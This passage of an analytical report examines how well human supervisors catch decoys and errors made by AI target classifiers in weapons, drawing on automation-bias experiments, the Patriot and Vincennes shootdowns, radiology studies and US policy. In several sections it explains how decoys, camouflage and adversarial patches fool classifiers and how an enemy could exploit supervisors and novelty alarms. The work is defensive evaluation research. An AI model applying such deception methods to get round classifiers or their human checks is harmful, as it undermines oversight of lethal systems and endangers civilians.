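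Cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). The totals of 516 and 1,592 appear to include every easier round with AI advice. The advice was correct in roughly half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. The paper's statistical model uses only rounds with wrong advice and gives higher rates, 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, but leaving out the rounds with correct advice explains nearly all of the increase, since halving the totals gives 7.8% and 18.0%.

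Even the higher rates include rounds in which the participant's first answer was wrong and the AI confirmed it. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%. If their first answers in the main test were equally accurate, cadets gave up about 10% of the correct answers that the AI disputed, and the public about 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but they come closer to measuring how often people abandon correct answers, which is what matters for a supervisor.

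The paper also reports that cadets and the public rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4% and 45.1% of the time), but the underlying counts make these figures hard to accept. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 of their 516 rounds, and the paper counts 229 of these as rejections. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89% of the rounds with correct advice, although they had been right 77% of the time during practice. In most of these rounds, the cadet and the AI had probably agreed from the start, so there was nothing to change. The 45% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often supervisors would make false vetoes.

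Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested as when they were told it was still in training. The description made little difference to members of the public. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well judged. In the experiment, however, the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. A supervisor could be in the same position when an enemy introduces a new paint scheme and the classifier's good test results are no longer a guide to its performance.

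Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task and took the test three years later than the public. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

Neither version of the experiment involved deception or novelty. Nobody had disguised the aircraft, and participants had practised on the features they needed. Participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice, so they could not miss something because the machine had failed to flag it.

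### What people miss when a machine points elsewhere

In *Target Cueing in Visual Search*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) had people look for targets hidden in terrain while a military display marked some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected, but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Similarly, a classifier's box around a truck could make a supervisor less likely to notice an unboxed launcher under the trees beside it, or an ambulance parked behind it.

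Seeing the whole image therefore helps a supervisor less if the classifier has already drawn boxes on it. A supervisor who doesn't notice the launcher can't disagree with the classifier about it.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Writers on automation bias often cite the two Patriot shootdowns in Iraq. In the Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed the British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

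*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) summarises the British inquiry's explanation of why Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile. The computer recognised such missiles partly by their flight path, and its criteria covered missiles from all over the world instead of only those that Iraq might have. The Tornado met the criteria when it began to descend towards its base in Kuwait, and the Patriot crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. The Tornado did not identify itself as friendly, most likely because its transponder had lost power without the aircrew knowing.

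According to the inquiry, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, much longer than the ten seconds or less that Americans for Responsible Innovation gives. If they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the computer would probably have corrected the label. But the Army had trained them to react quickly and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms.

Jovchevski and colleagues count both shootdowns as cases of automation bias. The British findings only partly support this for the Tornado, because the crew that fired had little evidence against the label. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace, and they had not received one of the sets of codes for identifying friendly aircraft. The American investigation concluded that they had followed the existing rules, according to DVIDS's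 *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The crew might still have doubted the symbol on general grounds, as Petrov doubted the report of five missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days and Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi missiles. It estimated that friendly objects in the air outnumbered enemy ones by 4,000 to one. An unidentified object was therefore far more likely to be friendly than a crew trained for heavy missile attacks would expect.

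Hawley also reports that a series of tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army never included this in operators' training, and users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), after 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of what else was in the air. The shootdowns are therefore weak evidence that people ignore their own judgement, because the Army had left these crews with little basis for judging for themselves.

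### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. Several accounts present this as the opposite of the Patriot cases. Kahn and colleagues write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the ship's Aegis system identified the aircraft as civilian but that the crew did not seem to recognise this. According to the West Point paper, the crew rejected a correct identification.

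The official record contradicts both versions. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft", so the crew had no correct label to reject. Aegis's altitude data accurately showed that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending.

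The crew made several mistakes within seven minutes, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. Soon after the airliner took off, a crew member picked up a military transponder code and reported an F-14 fighter. The code may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had to adjust the equipment by hand to follow a moving object and had left it pointed at the airfield, which Iran's air force also used. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be civilian, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label. Altitude reports were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then a crew member began to report, wrongly, that it was descending, and within about 30 seconds the captain decided to fire.

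The investigators could not explain the reports of a descent, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers an explanation. In its account, the captain asked about the aircraft by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. But the computer had given the airliner a new number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf, which was descending at that speed. If this is right, the crew accepted a correct answer about the wrong aircraft, and the computer's confusing reuse of track numbers contributed to the mistake.

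The chairman doubted that the altitude error had determined the captain's decision, since the captain would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as a possible attacker. In his review, the chairman cleared the captain and mostly blamed Iran, so others may weigh the errors differently.

When USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Captain Carlson of the nearby USS Sides had judged that the aircraft was an airliner, because it was climbing steadily and emitting none of an F-14's electronic signals. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave it a better picture. A supervisor who doubts a classifier's choice of target might stay silent for the same reason, particularly if the classifier uses sensor data that the supervisor cannot see.

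### Why the results vary so much

Professional pilots have done much worse than the West Point cadets. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mosier and others that simulated an engine fire. When an automated checklist wrongly called for shutting down the engine that was not burning, 75% of pilots shut it down, although cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. Of the pilots using a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

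| Participants | What they could check | How often they followed the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 135 students with a robot | Their memory of a brief image | 58% of rounds in which it disagreed |
| 423 people online with a robot | Their memory of a brief image | 67% of rounds in which it disagreed |
| Young public, aircraft task | A picture, for several seconds | 18% of rounds with wrong advice |
| West Point cadets, aircraft task | A picture, for several seconds | 8% of rounds with wrong advice |
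| Pilots, engine fire | Cockpit instruments | 75% of pilots given wrong advice |

These percentages measure slightly different things, but the differences between them affect how many decoys a supervisor catches. Suppose a supervisor examines 90% of the decoys and recognises 90% of those. The supervisor will catch 27% of all the decoys if they keep to their own judgement a third of the time, as people did in the second robot experiment, and 73% if they do so 90% of the time, as the cadets may have done.

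Being able to check the evidence probably explains much of the gap between the robot experiments and the aircraft task, but it cannot explain the behaviour of the pilots, who had working instruments and years of training. The order of events is one likely reason for the difference. In the aircraft task, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the pilots received an instruction while still working out what was wrong. The checklist also prescribed an action, and Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which automation bias was more common when a machine recommended an action than when it only helped with analysis. A supervisor who starts from the classifier's label and has to approve or reject an attack is in a situation closer to the pilots' than to the cadets'.

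The effect of viewing time is harder to isolate. People in the robot experiments saw each picture for 0.65 seconds and those in the aircraft task had at least 7 seconds, but the two tasks also differed in many other ways. In the nine-country experiment, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In those rounds, people had less time and the features were better hidden. The harder rounds also always came last, so tiredness may have contributed.

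Training can make people more or less likely to act on their own judgement. The British inquiry considered the Patriot crew fully trained, and part of that training was to trust the machine. Experience does not guarantee independent judgement either. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience. They also mention one in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not pointed out.

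A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in the West Point paper, found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied, which fits Heller's point about accurate machines. This bias is partly reasonable, since a machine that is nearly always right deserves more trust. But it also makes a supervisor least inclined to object after a long run of correct nominations, and an enemy can wait for such a run before putting out its decoys.

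People can also lose trust in a machine after seeing it fail. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain and had them decide, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, much as the Australian trainees stopped believing correct labels. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, sometimes to a higher level than the aid deserved. Supervisors who discover that they have attacked a few decoys could therefore start rejecting real launchers, which would also help the enemy.

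## Which forms of supervision help, and what machines can do instead

An armed force decides what its supervisors see, in what order and for how long, though it can do little about human eyesight or memory. It can also make the classifier harder to fool. These changes fix different failures, so a force that doesn't know why decoys are getting through may choose the wrong one.

| Change | What it improves | Main cost |
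|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the label | Independence from the classifier | Extra objects to judge |
| Background information or another sensor | The evidence a supervisor has | Time and equipment |
| Planted decoys | Attention to rare errors | False vetoes |
| Fewer cases per supervisor | The share examined properly | Staff or delay |
| Retraining the classifier | Recognition of known disguises | A gap before each update |
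| Combining sensors in software | The evidence the machine has | Missed targets, if both sensors must agree |
| Patch detector | Detection of adversarial patterns | False alarms |
| Novelty alarm | The choice of cases to study | Good decoys pass without a warning |

### What radiologists did with extra help

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared the value of background information with the value of an AI's predictions. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays. Sometimes they had only the image, and sometimes they also had the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, or both. The researchers scored the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

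Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The AI's estimates didn't reduce it significantly, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their answers towards its estimates. Gains in some cases cancelled losses in others. The estimates helped when they ruled out a disease with high confidence, and did harm when they were uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The model that best fitted their behaviour was roughly:

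new log-odds = 0.26 × AI evidence + 0.88 × old log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the disease is present. The AI evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the AI's estimate would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. An ideal radiologist would give both terms a weight of 1, but would count as AI evidence only what the AI's estimate added to their own reading.

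Treating the AI's estimate as independent of their own could have made the radiologists worse off than having no AI, because it sometimes pushed them in the wrong direction. Giving the AI too little weight could not have done so by itself. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and an AI puts a particular patient's chance at 30%. On its own, that estimate is a reason for concern. But a radiologist who has noticed a shadow and thinks the chance is 60% should probably lower that figure, since the AI examined the same shadow and gave a lower estimate. When the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them.

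A supervisor who became more confident after seeing a lukewarm score for "launcher" could be making the same mistake.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. Their method uses that estimate to decide where each case goes, which is reasonable when nobody has tampered with the X-rays. The same method would be dangerous for targets, because a good dummy launcher gets a high score. If a force left the confident cases to the machine, no person would check the most convincing dummies.

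### Judging first and knowing more

Hiding the classifier's label until the supervisor has answered protects the supervisor's independence only if the nominations are mixed with objects that the classifier rejected. If the screen shows only nominations, the supervisor already knows that the classifier labeled each one a suspected target. Adding one rejected object for every nomination would double the supervisor's work, but the supervisor might find some real targets among the rejected objects, and the force would learn how often the supervisor and the classifier disagree.

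People who judge a case before seeing the machine's answer may still combine it badly with their own. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed each case without the AI's estimate and then saw it. Agarwal and colleagues found the two mistakes in data from this group and one other.

A fixed rule, rather than the supervisor, could combine the supervisor's answer with the classifier's. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best combination of a radiologist's answer and the AI's would be more accurate than 86% of the radiologists, compared with 78% for the AI alone. A targeting system could use a much simpler rule that delays the attack whenever the supervisor's first answer differs from the classifier's label, until someone has taken a second look.

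Giving supervisors background information seems more worthwhile than making the label more prominent, although a 4% improvement is small and the experiment involved no deception. The most useful information is whatever the classifier does not already use, such as last week's pictures of the same field, intercepted radio traffic or an up-to-date list of schools.

### Planted decoys and more time

Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, then tell the screener whether the threat was real. A force could add pictures of decoys to a supervisor's stream of nominations in the same way. People tend to miss rare items, so making decoys seem more common should help the supervisor notice them.

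But planting decoys may make the supervisor more suspicious without making them any better at recognising decoys. The supervisor in the earlier examples has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.5 and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If 10 of 1,000 nominations are decoys, a supervisor who adjusts perfectly to that rate catches about 3 of them and rejects 1 real target. If the force then plants 100 more decoys, a tenth of what the supervisor sees is false. A supervisor who adjusts to the new rate catches between 6 and 7 of the original 10 decoys but rejects about 16 real targets. Planting decoys therefore prevents about four more wasted attacks, but the supervisor rejects about 15 more real targets. This is worthwhile if the false targets are ambulances, but not if they are plywood decoys.

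Planted decoys can also be used to measure supervisors' performance, because a supervisor who approves everything will soon approve a decoy. The force should plant only decoys that its own classifier has accepted, and ensure that approving one cannot launch a weapon. This is much easier at a command post than for an operator whose drone is already diving. The planted decoys also have to be updated as the enemy's change, or supervisors will learn to recognise outdated ones.

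More time per case helps if supervisors are skipping nominations, but it requires many more staff hours. The radiologists took 2.8 minutes per patient on average and still made the wrong treatment decision 27% of the time. If a person spent that long on each of the 5,000 targets a day that Maven can reportedly handle, the work would fill 29 eight-hour shifts. At ten seconds each, it would fill fewer than two. Supervisors also can't use extra time to find evidence that the camera didn't record.

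### Is a supervisor a new source of information?

R. V. Jones, a British physicist who worked in scientific intelligence during the Second World War, developed a principle that helps in comparing these designs. *Deception for the Cyber Defender* calls it "Jones Dilemma" and explains that deceiving someone becomes harder as they gain more sources that can confirm what is real. The guide advises deceivers to consider the sources they cannot influence, and a force should want more of those sources.

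The type of deception determines whether a person watching the classifier's video is an independent source of evidence. Adversarial patterns mostly don't fool people, so against them the supervisor is close to independent. A dummy launcher presents the same false evidence to the supervisor and the classifier, so the supervisor adds little except memory and general knowledge, such as knowing that launchers do not usually stand in a bog.

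A second sensor can catch more of the decoys that fool the classifier than a human supervisor does, even if the sensor is less accurate overall. In the earlier example, a supervisor who misjudged 20% of all decoys rejected only 20 of the 100 that had fooled the classifier, because the supervisor and the classifier often made the same errors. A radar that misjudged 30% of all decoys, but whose errors were independent of the camera's, would reject 70 of those 100.

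The radar keeps this advantage only until the enemy learns to fool it. If heated dummies with a realistic radar signature, such as Inflatech's, fooled the radar 90% of the time, the radar would reject only 10 of the 100, fewer than the supervisor would. But the enemy would have to pay for better dummies and keep their heaters running.

A supervisor who can see the radar picture, or who knows what was in the field yesterday, also adds a new source of evidence. It is therefore more useful to distinguish judges by whether they rely on the same evidence than by whether they are people or machines.

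### Combining sensors and retraining

Software can compare sensors without a supervisor, but the force still has to decide what the weapon should do when they disagree. Suppose the camera software recognises 90% of real launchers and accepts 50% of dummies, the radar software recognises 80% of real launchers and accepts 30% of dummies, and their errors are independent. If both must agree before an attack, the weapon attacks 72% of the launchers and 15% of the dummies. If either is enough, it attacks 98% of the launchers and 65% of the dummies. Requiring agreement reduces attacks on dummies but helps an enemy who uses camouflage, because a launcher only has to be hidden from one sensor to avoid attack.

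A person could settle the disagreements. With 100 launchers and 100 dummies, both sensors would identify 72 launchers and 15 dummies as targets to attack, and they would disagree about 26 launchers and 50 dummies. The supervisor would have 76 cases to study, about two-thirds of them decoys. Errors would no longer be rare in this work, so the supervisor would be less likely to miss them. But no one would check the 15 dummies that both sensors misidentified.

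Retraining works on disguises that somebody has already found, as it did with the false bright spots in RAND's radar test, but in war it can take too long. If an enemy changes its paint every month and the force needs two weeks to collect pictures, retrain the classifier and distribute it, the classifier will be out of date half the time.

Retraining also depends on people more than it seems to, because someone has to notice the striped trucks that the classifier missed and label them correctly. Retraining can also only teach the classifier differences that the sensor records. If a dummy and a launcher produce the same picture, labelling thousands of examples will not help the classifier tell them apart.

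### Patch detectors and novelty alarms

A patch detector searches an image for adversarial patterns instead of vehicles. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten digitally pasted ten published patches onto 1,667 satellite images, varying their size and position, and trained a detector to find them. On 1,029 separate test images, the detector scored 0.999 on a scale where 1 means finding every patch with no false alarms. Van Etten concludes that patches this easy to find can hardly be called camouflage.

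The test images contained the same ten patches as the training images, so the result shows that software can recognise known patches but not whether it can find new ones. Van Etten left "stealthy" patches for later work. The barely visible patches that Dutta and Zhang tested in 2025 and the angular camouflage that Fraunhofer published in 2026 are closer to what a careful enemy would use.

False alarms could also be a bigger problem in the field. A detector that wrongly flagged one clean image in 1,000 would look excellent in a laboratory. But if it searched 100,000 clean images and 10 with real patches, it would raise about 100 false alarms and at most 10 correct ones. An enemy could cause more false alarms by spreading printed sheets over empty ground.

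A novelty alarm is more general. It measures how far an input is from the training data, usually by comparing patterns of activity inside the classifier, and flags any input beyond a set distance. It can also alert a supervisor. In the prediction experiments by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues, a warning that a case was unfamiliar helped people correct an algorithm.

The alarm is weak against decoys because their makers try to make them look familiar. *FindMeIfYouCan*, the 2025 study of object detectors, found that detectors could locate unfamiliar objects more easily when they resembled the training objects than when they were very strange, but were also more likely to mistake them for something familiar. The study used everyday photographs in which the resemblance was accidental, whereas a decoy's designer creates it on purpose.

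An alarm can make supervision worse. Suppose a classifier nominates 1,000 objects: 900 real targets, 50 civilian vehicles of a type missing from its training data, and 50 convincing dummies. The alarm flags 80% of the civilian vehicles but only 5% of the real targets and 5% of the dummies. Without the alarm, the supervisor has time to examine only 30% of the nominations properly and catches 24% of all errors. With the alarm, the supervisor studies only the flagged cases, about 88, and catches 81% of the errors among them.

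| | Civilian vehicles spared, of 50 | Dummies rejected, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor hurries through all 1,000 | 12 | 12 |
| Supervisor studies only flagged cases | 32 | 2 |

The alarm raises the number of errors caught from 24 to 34 and helps most where civilians are at risk. But the supervisor with the alarm rejects hardly any dummies, and an enemy who notices will build more of them. If all 100 wrong nominations were dummies, the hurried supervisor would reject 24 and the one with the alarm about 4. A message that an object looks familiar would be worse still, because it would reassure the supervisor about dummies, which are built to look familiar.

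A force could reduce this risk by also sending the supervisor a random sample of unflagged nominations and every case in which two sensors disagree, so the alarm is not the only trigger for a closer look.

### A test that could settle the question

An experiment could measure how much a supervisor adds. An independent team would build deceptions that neither the classifier's developers nor the supervisors had seen, and show each one to the machine alone, people alone, and people working with the machine. The machine should have whatever second sensor or alarm the force would rely on if it removed the supervisor.

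People who have judged a dummy once may remember it, so one group of supervisors would have to work with the machine and a different group without it. Each group would need a fair number of people, since they can differ as widely as the radiologists who looked for forged mammograms.

The number of deceptions matters as much as the number of people. To distinguish a catch rate p₁ from a catch rate p₂, the usual approximation for each arm of the experiment is:

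n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The constants set a 5% chance of finding a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of finding a real one. For catch rates of 50% and 70%, n is about 90. Because every arm uses the same deceptions, one set of roughly that size could serve all three. For catch rates of 50% and 60%, n would be more than 380.

These have to be distinct deceptions. Ninety photographs of one inflatable launcher mostly show how convincing that launcher is. If the team photographed nine dummies ten times each, and results for the same dummy had a correlation of 0.8, the 90 pictures would give about as much information as 11 independent ones. The set should also not mix types of deception in a way that hides weak points. Thirty dummies, thirty camouflaged vehicles and thirty adversarial patterns would give an overall catch rate, but the margin of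 error for each type would be about 18 percentage points either way.

The test also needs many real targets and civilian objects, to reveal false vetoes and keep deceptions rare. If half the pictures were decoys, supervisors would be more alert than they are at work. If decoys make up 2% of nominations, a test with 90 decoys needs 4,500 nominations. At 30 seconds each, that is 37.5 hours of work, which several supervisors could share.

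Comparing the arms would show what to fix. Suppose people working alone recognise 60% of the decoys that fooled the classifier, but people who see its label reject only 25%. Supervisors can tell decoys from real targets in that case, so the force should change the display, the pace or the training. If people working alone recognise only 10%, no display will help much and the money should go to another sensor. If the machine with its extra sensor stops as many decoys alone as with a supervisor, and misses no more real targets, the supervisor adds nothing against that kind of deception.

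The result would hold only until developers trained on the 90 deceptions. The next version of the classifier would then need a new set. Ninety physical dummies are expensive, but building them is probably better than discovering in a war whether the classifier can be deceived.

### What American policy requires

US policy requires tests against an enemy who adapts, but it does not require this comparison. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It lists decoys among the possible causes of failure. The requirement covers autonomous weapons and "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Scharre (2023) pointed out that the previous version required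 testing to "ensure" this performance, which was a stricter standard.

The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's AI using new data, and the armed services must watch for changes in the environment that call for more testing. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Those weapons need new approval if the countermeasures the Pentagon expects change substantially, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

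The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review. A drone whose operator selects every target could therefore encounter a completely new kind of dummy without triggering that review, though the rules on testing and monitoring would still apply. The exemption makes sense if the operator is a good safeguard against new deceptions, which is disputed. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software such as Maven, which finds targets but does not fire at them.

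The Department of Defense asks for unintended attacks to fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, but it sets no minimum number of deceptions and no required catch rate. It does not require testers to compare a weapon's performance with and without a supervisor, and it does not require a supervisor for every attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that "human judgment over the use of force" can mean that a person assesses the situation and launches a weapon, which then operates by itself.

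These rules may soon change. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to rewrite the directive. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write into law the requirement to test against adaptive adversaries. The House version of the bill was less specific, and the Pentagon office that would have to enforce the requirement faced a proposed two-thirds budget cut.

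The Senate draft would also require weapons to record how they selected targets, and would set up a central collection of failures and near misses. Testers could draw on it for realistic deceptions, but it would contain only decoys that somebody had eventually recognised, so they would still have to invent more convincing ones.
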